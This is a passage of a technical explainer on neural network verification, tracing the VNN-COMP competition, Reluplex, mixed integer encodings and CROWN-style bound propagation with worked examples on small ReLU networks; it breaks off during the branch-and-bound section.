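# The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) and what its results show about scalability

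## What it means to verify a neural network

In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, programs try to prove or refute stated properties of trained neural networks within a time limit. The 2026 competition included thirteen programs and 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

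Researchers call a program of this kind a verifier. It treats a trained network as a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so one can ask, as with any other function, which outputs the network $N$ can produce when its inputs come from a given set.

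A property pairs a set of inputs $X$ with a set of outputs $F$ that must not occur. It holds if

$$N(x) \notin F \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

and a single $x$ in $X$ with $N(x)$ in $F$, a counterexample, refutes it. The definition in Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, comes to the same thing. It has a "pre-condition" on the input and a "post-condition" that the output has to meet, and $F$ is whatever fails the post-condition.

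The running case here is local robustness of an image classifier. Such a network computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score wins. Take an image $x$ that the network puts in class $t$, and let an adversary change every input value by at most $\epsilon$. The network is locally robust at $x$ if

$$\arg\max_i N(x')_i = t \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon.$$

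So $X$ is a small box around the image, and $F$ contains every list of scores in which some other class scores at least as high as $t$. One 2026 benchmark (a set of related problems that the organisers score together) uses small colour photographs and $\epsilon = 1/255$, a single step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The formula covers only the area around one image, and it does not require $t$ to be the correct class. A proof of robustness therefore does not show that a network is accurate. The two networks in that benchmark classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of ordinary test images correctly.

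Other properties relate more directly to safety. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and engineers built prototype networks for it that give advice such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked several properties of these networks. One is roughly that if an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, straight ahead and closing, the network must not rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice.

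### Testing, and the answers a verifier can give

Running the network on many inputs from $X$ can refute a property but can never prove it. $X$ contains infinitely many points, and the network may fail between the ones that a tester happened to try. It takes very little to build such a failure. With the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, the expression

$$\tfrac{1}{\delta}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-\delta) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-2\delta)\right]$$

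is zero everywhere except for a spike of height 1 and width $2\delta$, so for any finite list of tests there is a tiny network that passes them all and fails in a gap. With many inputs a tester cannot even visit the extremes: the box around an image of 3,072 values has $2^{3072}$ corners, a number with 925 digits. Earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient for the networks for the same reason. An adversarial attack, which searches deliberately for a failing input, is a better way of looking. But as Brix and colleagues point out, a failed attack does not show that the property holds.

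Each instance in the contest consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A verifier may return "holds", which means that no counterexample exists anywhere in $X$, or "violated", which means that it has found one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. There is no such quick check for "holds", so trust in that result depends on the verifier's method. If the time runs out, or the verifier gives up early and returns "unknown", the instance stays open. The property may still be true and the method too weak to prove it. The contest's files use "unsat" for "holds" and "sat" for "violated" because each file describes what would count as a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" means that nothing fits the description.

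A verifier is sound if it never reports "holds" for a property that fails, and complete if it would reach an answer on every instance given enough time. A program that always printed "unknown" would be sound but not complete. Among the 2026 entries, whose developers' descriptions Ladner and colleagues reprint, SobolBox is unsound and SuperSimple is incomplete. SobolBox samples the input set, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports "unsat", meaning that the property holds, if the range of outputs found contains no violation. The true range may be wider and include one, and the developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, first tries an attack and then computes a range that encloses the true one. If the enclosing range avoids the forbidden set, the property holds. Otherwise SuperSimple returns "unknown", however much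 time it has.

Both notions refer to exact arithmetic. Verifiers and networks run on rounded numbers, and the contest's rules have had to deal with the difference.

### ReLUs and the number of cases

Verification is difficult because of a network's nonlinear steps. Without them, the layers would combine into one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and each verification question would become a linear program, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes. Linear programs are problems of optimizing a linear function under linear constraints, and fast algorithms for them have existed for decades.

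The most common nonlinear step in the competition's networks is the ReLU, used in the spike above. It has two linear pieces. When its input is positive, it outputs the input unchanged and the neuron is active. When its input is negative, it outputs zero and the neuron is inactive. If the input has the same sign for every point of $X$, the neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace the ReLU with a fixed linear function. If the sign can vary across $X$, the neuron is unstable, which complicates verification.

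Consider a network with two inputs, each free to vary between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The property to verify is that $f$ is always above 0. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ can be anything from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable and there are four cases.

| $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $f$ in this case | Smallest value |
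|---|---|---|---|
| positive or 0 | positive or 0 | $3 - 2x_1$ | 1 |
| positive or 0 | negative | $3 - x_1 - x_2$ | 1 |
| negative | positive or 0 | $3 - x_1 + x_2$ | 1 |
| negative | negative | $3$ | 3 |

In each row, $f$ is linear on a region with straight edges, so one linear program finds its minimum there. The smallest value across all rows is 1, so the property holds.

With $n$ unstable neurons there are up to $2^n$ such rows. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and $2^{300}$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues found that using a general-purpose solver on these cases was practical only for very small networks.

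### What the hardness result implies

There is good reason to think that no method avoids this growth on every network. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Problems of this class have solutions that are easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds them in polynomial time on every input, and most computer scientists believe that there is none. (Proving that no counterexample exists is the mirror image, which theorists call coNP-hard, and it is no easier.)

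The argument builds a network out of a logic puzzle. In 3-SAT one has to choose true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list comes out true, each clause having three parts. The clause "A or B or not C" turns into

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big),$$

which equals 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. Add up all $m$ clauses and the output reaches $m$ exactly when some choice satisfies the whole list. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach $m$ would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

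The original proof had gaps. It needs to restrict the inputs to values near 0 and 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the component meant to do this also accepts every value in between. They replaced it with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$, which is zero only at 0 and 1, and the theorem still holds. They also found that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so the hardness does not require a deep network.

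Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network, but one could still be fast on most of the networks people train. The 2017 experiments by Katz and colleagues suggested this was possible. After their program had fixed about 10% of the ReLUs as active or inactive, the resulting bounds often determined the states of all the others. They proved the property about the oncoming intruder on 42 networks with 52,080 case splits in total, far fewer than the $2^{300}$ possible combinations of ReLU states in each network.

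Verification can remain hard even when a network's weights do not line up exactly, so the slight randomness of real training does not guarantee that it becomes easy. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) added random noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight of an adversarially chosen network. He proved that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on all the resulting networks, under the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems efficiently. He notes that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. How hard they are is an empirical question, and a yearly contest on trained networks is one way to collect evidence on it.

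### Four measures of size

A network's size usually means its number of parameters (weights and biases). This number largely determines how much memory the network uses and how long one pass through it takes, and therefore the time and memory a verifier needs for each step, but it does not determine how many steps the verifier needs.

The number of neurons indicates how hard a network is to verify better than the number of parameters does, because it limits how many cases a verifier may have to check. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters but only 300 ReLUs.

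The number of unstable neurons is a still better guide to difficulty, and it depends on both the network and the property. In the two-input example above, if the box is centred on $(0.7, 0)$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.3, then $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both stay between 0.1 and 1.3. Both neurons are therefore stable, $f$ is just $3 - 2x_1$, and the same network has one case to check instead of four. In general, a larger $\epsilon$ makes more neurons unstable, so a claim that someone "verified" a network means little unless it gives the $\epsilon$.

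The fourth measure is the effective input dimension, the number of input values that the property allows to vary. If it is small, most of the possible patterns of active and inactive neurons never occur. For $d$ inputs and $\ell$ layers (all but the last with ReLUs) of at most $n$ neurons each, the number of regions on which the network is linear grows at most like $n^{(\ell-1)d}$. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that checking these regions one by one is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six hidden layers of about 50 neurons, the formula gives $50^{30}$, or roughly $10^{51}$. This is far fewer than the $2^{300}$ possible activation patterns but still too many to check, so a verifier has to handle most regions without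 visiting them individually.

These measures can point in opposite directions, as some of the 2026 benchmarks show. The figures are those of Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters | Effective input dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| TLLVerifyBench | Two-level lattice networks, a special fully connected design | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
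| ViT | Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The largest lattice network has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers (image models built on the architecture behind today's language models), but its properties let only two input values vary, compared with 3,072 for the transformers. The VGGNet16 row includes some properties that let a single pixel change and others that let all 150,528 input values change, so saying that a verifier handled a network with 138 million parameters can describe quite different achievements.

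### Interval arithmetic on the small network

Since going through the cases is infeasible beyond small networks, verifiers begin with bounds that are quick to compute. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the computation with a range that must contain it and carries the ranges forward layer by layer. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Subtracting $[l, u]$ is the same as adding $[-u, -l]$. A ReLU turns $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$.

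On the example network, with both inputs in $[-1, 1]$ again, the computation is short:

1. $x_1 + x_2$ lies in $[-2, 2]$, and so does $x_1 - x_2$.
2. Each ReLU therefore outputs something in $[0, 2]$.
3. $f$ lies in $[3 - 2 - 2,\; 3 - 0 - 0] = [-1, 3]$.

The true range is $[1, 3]$. The lower bound of −1 is sound, since $f$ never falls below it, but it does not rule out values of 0 or less. A verifier with no other method would have to return "unknown" even though the property holds.

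Steps 1 and 2 are exact, so all the loss of precision occurs in step 3. The ReLU of $x_1 + x_2$ reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), and the ReLU of $x_1 - x_2$ only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic does not track which input produced which value, so it allows for both at once. On the smaller box around (0.7, 0), the same calculation gives a lower bound of $3 - 1.3 - 1.3 = 0.4$, which is enough to prove the property, although the true minimum there is still 1. In a deep network, the slack builds up from layer to layer and makes stable neurons look unstable, which adds cases that do not exist. The contest's leading verifiers rely on two remedies, linear relaxation and branching. Linear relaxation bounds each quantity by linear functions of the inputs, which preserves some of the information that intervals discard. Branching splits the problem into cases like the four in the table.

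## 2017 to 2020: the first provers and the first competition

Before 2017, exact verification worked only on tiny networks. According to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Other methods avoided checking each ReLU's active and inactive cases separately by choosing an input region so small that every ReLU stayed either active or inactive throughout it. Each team chose its own test problems.

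Katz and colleagues chose the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system. Its developers had planned to store the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The table could be replaced by 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side) and selects the one with the lowest score. All 45 networks have the same shape, with 300 ReLUs each.

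### Reluplex

Reluplex, written by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts by giving the variables values that satisfy all the equations, though some may lie outside their permitted ranges. It repeatedly moves one of these values back into range and adjusts others to keep the equations true. It stops when every value is in range, or when one is out of range and no other variable can be adjusted within its own range to bring it closer, which proves that there is no solution.

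Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily lets their values violate the ReLU function. Once every variable is within its range, it repairs a violated ReLU by changing one of the two values. It splits the problem into active and inactive cases for a ReLU only after repairing that ReLU five times.

The two-input network from the previous section shows how this goes. Write $b_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $b_2 = x_1 - x_2$ for the inputs of the two ReLUs and $r_1$, $r_2$ for their outputs, so that $f = 3 - r_1 - r_2$. Suppose someone claims that $f$ is always above 1.5, which is false. Reluplex looks for a point where $f \le 1.5$:

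1. All variables start at 0 except $f$, which is 3 and therefore too large. Raising $r_1$ to 1.5 brings $f$ down to 1.5.
2. Now $r_1$ is 1.5 while $b_1$ is 0, so the first ReLU disagrees. Reluplex sets $b_1$ to 1.5.
3. The inputs must then add up to 1.5. With $x_1$ at its maximum of 1, $x_2$ becomes 0.5.
4. This makes $b_2$ equal to 0.5 while $r_2$ is still 0. Setting $r_2$ to 0.5 lowers $f$ to 1, and everything agrees.

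The point (1, 0.5) is a counterexample, and the search needed no case split.

Reluplex proves the original property, that $f$ is always above 0, by tightening ranges. A violation would need $r_1 + r_2 \ge 3$. Neither ReLU output can exceed 2, so each would have to be at least 1, which makes both ReLUs active. Then $f = 3 - 2x_1$, and $x_1$ would have to be at least 1.5, which is outside its range. Interval arithmetic could not settle this property because it runs forward from the inputs and never uses the assumption that the property fails.

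Reluplex had to split on the aircraft networks, but the nesting stayed well below 300 levels, and the highest average depth for any property was 69. When a contradiction stemmed from an early split, the program could undo several later splits at once. For speed, it used floating-point numbers, measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded $10^{-6}$. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

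### Ten properties of a collision avoidance system

They tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one. The times in the table are totals over the networks that Reluplex settled.

| | Property | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, slow intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | holds on 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 4.6 days |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | violated on 35, holds on 1 | 23 hours |
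| 3 | Intruder ahead and closing: "clear of conflict" is not the best advice | holds on 42 | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: same requirement | holds on 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, coming from the left: "strong right" | holds on 1 | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | holds on 1 | 2.1 days |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout on 1 | |
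| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated on 1 | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | holds on 1 | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | holds on 1 | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 combinations of network and property in about ten days of running time. It found violations of properties 2 and 8. The researchers later decided that the behaviour violating property 2 was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the property was at fault. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown it, and the team planned to fix it by retraining.

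The networks are all the same size, so the differences in time come mostly from the properties. Property 4 took about five minutes per network. It confines the intruder to a 300-foot band of distances almost straight ahead, on a fixed heading. Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, allows any distance up to 60,760 feet and any angle.

*Reluplex* also compared its algorithm with general-purpose solvers on eight easier problems, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three in a second each and timed out whenever it had to split cases. Researchers still build on the algorithm, as in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks. In these networks, the standard design for images, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer before it.

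### Mixed integer programming

Gurobi's poor showing did not mean that general optimizers were useless for verification. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, got far better results from such solvers by encoding the ReLUs more tightly. A mixed integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $r$, the encoding adds one variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

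$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge z, \qquad r \le u\,a, \qquad r \le z - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $r = 0$, and the second then requires $z \le 0$, so the neuron is inactive. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $r = z$, and the first requires $z \ge 0$, so it is active. The encoding is therefore exact, and stable neurons don't need the variable $a$. To check robustness, the verifier adds the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the right one, so any solution is a counterexample.

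Any $l$ and $u$ that give a wide enough range allow the same solutions, but the choice greatly affects speed. A solver first lets each $a$ be any fraction between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program and gives a bound on the answer. It then branches on $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ where the bound is too weak. On the two-input network, the correct range of −2 to 2 for both ReLUs gives an initial lower bound of 0 on $f$. Interval arithmetic gave −1, and the true minimum is 1. Branching then proves the property in three cases, each with a minimum of 1. An unnecessarily wide range of −10 to 10 gives an initial bound of −8. Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi an encoding with "a very large positive constant" in place of $l$ and $u$, which probably contributed to Gurobi's timeouts.

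Tjeng and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into the ranges. Their program first computes them by interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs for tighter ranges only for neurons that still look unstable. They tested each idea by removing it, on a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The full program took 3.5 seconds per image. Computing the ranges for all possible images, instead of for the small box around the given one, raised this to 58 seconds. Replacing $l$ and $u$ with a single symmetric limit raised it to about 4,600 seconds.

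They used this program to determine, for the first time, the exact share of test images on which an MNIST classifier could fail when each pixel changes by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share was 4.38%, and they proved that no such change could make the classifier fail on any other test image. A strong adversarial attack had found failures on only 4.11%.

Their timings are also early evidence on what makes a network hard to verify. All five networks below classify MNIST digits, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1 for each.

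| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, average | Seconds per image, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Fully connected, certified training by another method | 500 | 298 | 312 |
| Fully connected, trained on attacks | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |

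Certified training means training a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. The network that took longest to verify had only 500 ReLUs, while the one with 48,064 took about a seventh of the time. The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, yet one took almost forty times as long as the other. The number of unstable ReLUs explains much of the variation in time, but not all of it. The program could never rule out any of the wrong classes in advance for the 500-ReLU network, but it ruled out almost seven of the nine on average for the large convolutional network.

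The same caution applies to the largest network in the study, which had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The program timed out on only 0.31% of images. But the network had undergone certified training with a fairly large $\epsilon$ of 8/255, and it misclassified 72.93% of ordinary test images, so there was no robustness to prove for those images.

### Why the papers could not be compared

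Tjeng and colleagues reported that their program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They ran their program on 8 processor cores with 8 gigabytes of memory, but took the Reluplex times from another group's paper. Both programs were timed on finding the smallest change that fools a digit classifier, a different task from proving the aircraft properties. Four other teams had written verifiers based on mixed integer programming, but none had released its code, so Tjeng and colleagues estimated the speed of those verifiers by disabling parts of their own program.

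Time limits varied too. Katz and colleagues allowed the general-purpose solvers four hours per problem, while Tjeng and colleagues usually allowed 20 minutes per image. Which method did better could also depend on the network. On the slowest network in the table above, an older method that could not always reach an answer proved robustness for 372 images on which the new program ran out of time.

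As the field grew, this became a general problem. Dozens of papers on verification were appearing every year, many with their own benchmarks, and Brix and colleagues note that authors may spend more time tuning their own method to those benchmarks than tuning the methods they compare it with. Practitioners could not tell from the literature which verifier to use.

### The 2020 competition

The VNN-COMP website traces the contest back to a workshop at a 2019 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The first call for entries went out on 11 February 2020, according to the website of the next year's workshop, VNN20 (2020). Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University chaired the contest. Johnson (2020), in *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation*, described it as a "friendly" competition without rankings "given the infancy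 of the area". Its main purpose was to share and standardise benchmarks and to learn which methods worked on which problems. The chairs modelled it on existing contests in software verification and hybrid systems. The 2020 workshop was to meet in Los Angeles in July alongside the Computer-Aided Verification conference, but both moved online.

Eight teams took part, with five benchmarks in three categories:

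- fully connected networks with ReLUs, on ACAS Xu and MNIST;
- fully connected networks with sigmoid and tanh functions, which are smooth curves instead of two straight pieces, on MNIST;
- convolutional networks, on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The largest network in the 2020 competition had 855,600 parameters. Only one team entered all three categories. The entries included MIPVerify, by Tjeng and colleagues. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, was listed as an interested tool but did not compete until 2021, when alpha-beta-CROWN also first competed.

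Each team ran its own program on its own machines, which had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 gigabytes of memory, so Brix and colleagues concluded that the reported results were not comparable. There was no winner. SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London, wrote that its two entries, Venus and VeriNet, were "among the top-performing" in several benchmarks. The group had also supplied the three fully connected MNIST networks. The organisers' report on this edition remained a draft on Overleaf, a collaborative writing website.

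The 2020 competition did not show which verifier was best or how far any of them scaled, but it did produce a set of shared problems. The organisers responded in 2021 by running every program themselves on rented machines of similar cost. Some of the 2020 problems did not stay useful as tests for long. The organisers kept a group of CIFAR-10 networks from that year as an unscored extra, but after the 2022 competition so few instances were still unsolved that the group was not much use for measuring progress.

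### ACAS Xu since the first competition

ACAS Xu is the problem with the longest record. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that the organisers checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. They limited each instance to 116 seconds so the whole set would fit into six hours. The original run times had ranged from seconds to days.

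That limit was hard to meet. On an example instance of property 2 given by Bak and colleagues, five of the twelve entries proved the property, taking 6.4 to 64.8 seconds. Marabou was among those that ran out of time, and alpha-beta-CROWN, the overall winner that year, was the slowest of the five. ACAS Xu was still a contest benchmark in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues.

These times partly reflect tuning, which the 2021 rules allowed for each benchmark. The ACAS Xu networks also have only five inputs, so OVAL, one of the 2021 entries, can split the input box into smaller boxes, each with fewer unstable ReLUs. This works less well for an image with 3,072 free values, because there are far too many dimensions to split. The ACAS Xu results are therefore weak evidence about image classifiers, even ones with few neurons.

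## 2018 to 2021: how the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier works

Reluplex and the mixed integer programs solved cases exactly, one at a time. The alpha-beta-CROWN verifier uses rougher bounds that take much less computation, and it works on thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Its main parts come from four papers that appeared between 2018 and 2021. CROWN is the bounding method, and alpha and beta are two sets of numbers that the verifier adjusts to tighten the bounds.

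The two-input network from the first section can show most of this. Its formula is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 1, and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1. The property to prove here is slightly harder than before: $f$ is always at least 0.5.

### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which keeps the link to the inputs that interval arithmetic loses. It does so by enclosing every unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, then

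$$a z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } a \in [0, 1].$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, the points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the graph for any slope between 0 and 1. A stable ReLU doesn't need these bounding lines because its graph is already a straight line.

CROWN then works backwards from the output to the inputs:

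1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive, and with its upper line if its weight is negative. Either replacement can only make the sum smaller, so the result is a lower bound on the output.
3. The bound is now linear in the ReLU inputs. Each of these is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so substitute those sums and collect the terms.
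4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's own inputs remain.

The end product is a single linear function $A \cdot x + d$ that never exceeds the output anywhere in the input set. Finding its minimum takes no solver. On a box of half-width $\epsilon$ around an image $x_0$, the minimum is

$$A \cdot x_0 - \epsilon \sum_i |A_i| + d,$$

because the worst input moves each value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the sum.

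In the two-input network both ReLUs have weight −1, so both get their upper lines. Their inputs range from −2 to 2, which makes the upper line $\tfrac12 z + 1$, and

$$f \;\ge\; 3 - \left[\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1\right] - \left[\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1\right] = 1 - x_1.$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, which interval arithmetic does not capture. The smallest value of $1 - x_1$ on the box is 0. This bound is better than −1 and equals the starting bound that a linear program gave for the mixed integer encoding, but it is still below 0.5.

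The upper line depends on $l$ and $u$, which the method needs for every neuron. CROWN finds them with the same backward pass, treating each hidden neuron in turn as if it were the output, and this takes most of the computation. For a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, Zhang and colleagues report a total time on the order of $m^2 n^3$, so doubling the width multiplies the time by about eight. This is slow for large networks, but the time grows polynomially, whereas the number of cases grows exponentially.

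Wide ranges also weaken the bound. The gap between the ReLU and its upper line is largest at $z = 0$, where it equals $-ul/(u-l)$. This gap is 1 for a range of −2 to 2 and two thirds for a range of −1 to 2.

Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper line. CROWN chose $a = 1$ if $u$ is at least as large as $|l|$ and $a = 0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, this increased the average certified $\epsilon$ by 26% and roughly doubled the computing time, from 9 to 17 seconds per image. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They also derived lines for the tanh, sigmoid and arctan functions, which took about 20% more computing time than ReLUs. When CROWN's bound was too low to decide a question,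 the method had no way to improve it.

### The backward pass as a library

At first, researchers had to derive linear bound propagation separately for each new type of network. They published separate versions, each with its own code, for residual networks (in which some connections skip layers), recurrent networks, graph networks and transformers. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) compared this with the time when programmers had to work out gradients by hand for each network they designed. Their library, auto_LiRPA (LiRPA is short for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis"), computes the bounds automatically for models written in PyTorch, a machine learning framework.

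The library treats a network as a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and the edges show which results feed into which operations. The backward pass starts at the output node and passes coefficients back along the edges. Because a node can feed several others, the algorithm adds up the coefficients arriving at each node and counts how many of the operations that use its result are still unprocessed. It processes the node only when that count reaches zero.

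The residual network $y = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, shows why the verifier adds the contributions of both branches before computing a numerical bound. The skip connection contributes $x$. The ReLU has a negative weight, so its upper line, $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12$, contributes $-\tfrac12 x - \tfrac12$. Together they give $y \ge \tfrac12 x - \tfrac12$, which is at least −1, the exact minimum. Bounding the two branches separately would give −2.

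auto_LiRPA's bounds are also differentiable, which means that the software can compute how a bound would change if one nudged any number that went into it. Xu and colleagues used this for certified training, in which the bound becomes part of what the network learns to improve. They trained DenseNet and ResNeXt image classifiers and a transformer this way, and reached Tiny ImageNet, an image dataset with more classes than earlier methods of this kind could handle. The verifier makes a different use of the same gradients: it leaves the network alone and improves the bound.

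### Alpha: tuning the slopes

Every slope $a$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the best final bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, did this by gradient ascent, a method that later papers call alpha-CROWN. The two-input network can't illustrate it, since both of its ReLUs have negative weights and use only upper lines. A network with one input can:

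$$g(x) = 0.1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

Its true minimum is 0.1. The first ReLU gets the lower line $ax$. The second has an input between −1.5 and 0.5, so its upper line works out as $0.25x + 0.25$. The backward pass gives

$$g(x) \;\ge\; -0.15 + (a - 0.25)\,x,$$

and the minimum over the range is $-0.15 - |a - 0.25|$. CROWN's rule sets $a = 1$ here, for a bound of −0.9. Gradient ascent measures how the bound responds to a small change in $a$, moves $a$ a little in the better direction, keeps it between 0 and 1, and repeats. It ends up near $a = 0.25$ and a bound of −0.15. The search can stop at any point without risk, because every intermediate value of $a$ gives a sound bound too.

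A real network has at least one such slope for every unstable neuron. The area rule sets each slope using only its own neuron, while the gradient reflects the slope's effect on the output.

Tuning the slopes can give a better bound than a linear program. If $l$ and $u$ stay the same and no ReLU has been split, the best possible slopes produce exactly the bound that a linear programming solver would find. But $l$ and $u$ come from backward passes that have slopes of their own. Tuning those narrows the ranges, which lowers the upper lines and improves the final bound. In a linear program, the ranges must be constants, since turning them into variables would make the problem nonlinear. In an example that Xu and colleagues plotted over 200 steps, the bound started well below the linear program's and soon overtook it with tuning. A new linear program built on the improved ranges gave a slightly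 better bound, but the tuned bound was one or two orders of magnitude faster to compute.

### Branch and bound

Tuning alone doesn't prove that $g$ is positive, and it doesn't help with $f$. The verifier next splits the problem using branch and bound, an old technique from optimization. As Xu and colleagues recount, Rudy Bunel and others showed in 2018 that many existing verifiers were versions of it. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU and considers two cases, one where its input is at least 0 and one where it is below 0. In each case this ReLU is a straight line and needs no relaxation. The verifier bounds both cases, drops any that meets the target, and splits the others again.

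For $f \ge 0.5$, the CROWN bound on the whole box was 0, so the verifier splits on $x_1 + x_2$:

- If $x_1 + x_2$ is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and only the second needs its upper line. This gives $f \ge 2 - \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)$, which is at least 1. The case is settled.
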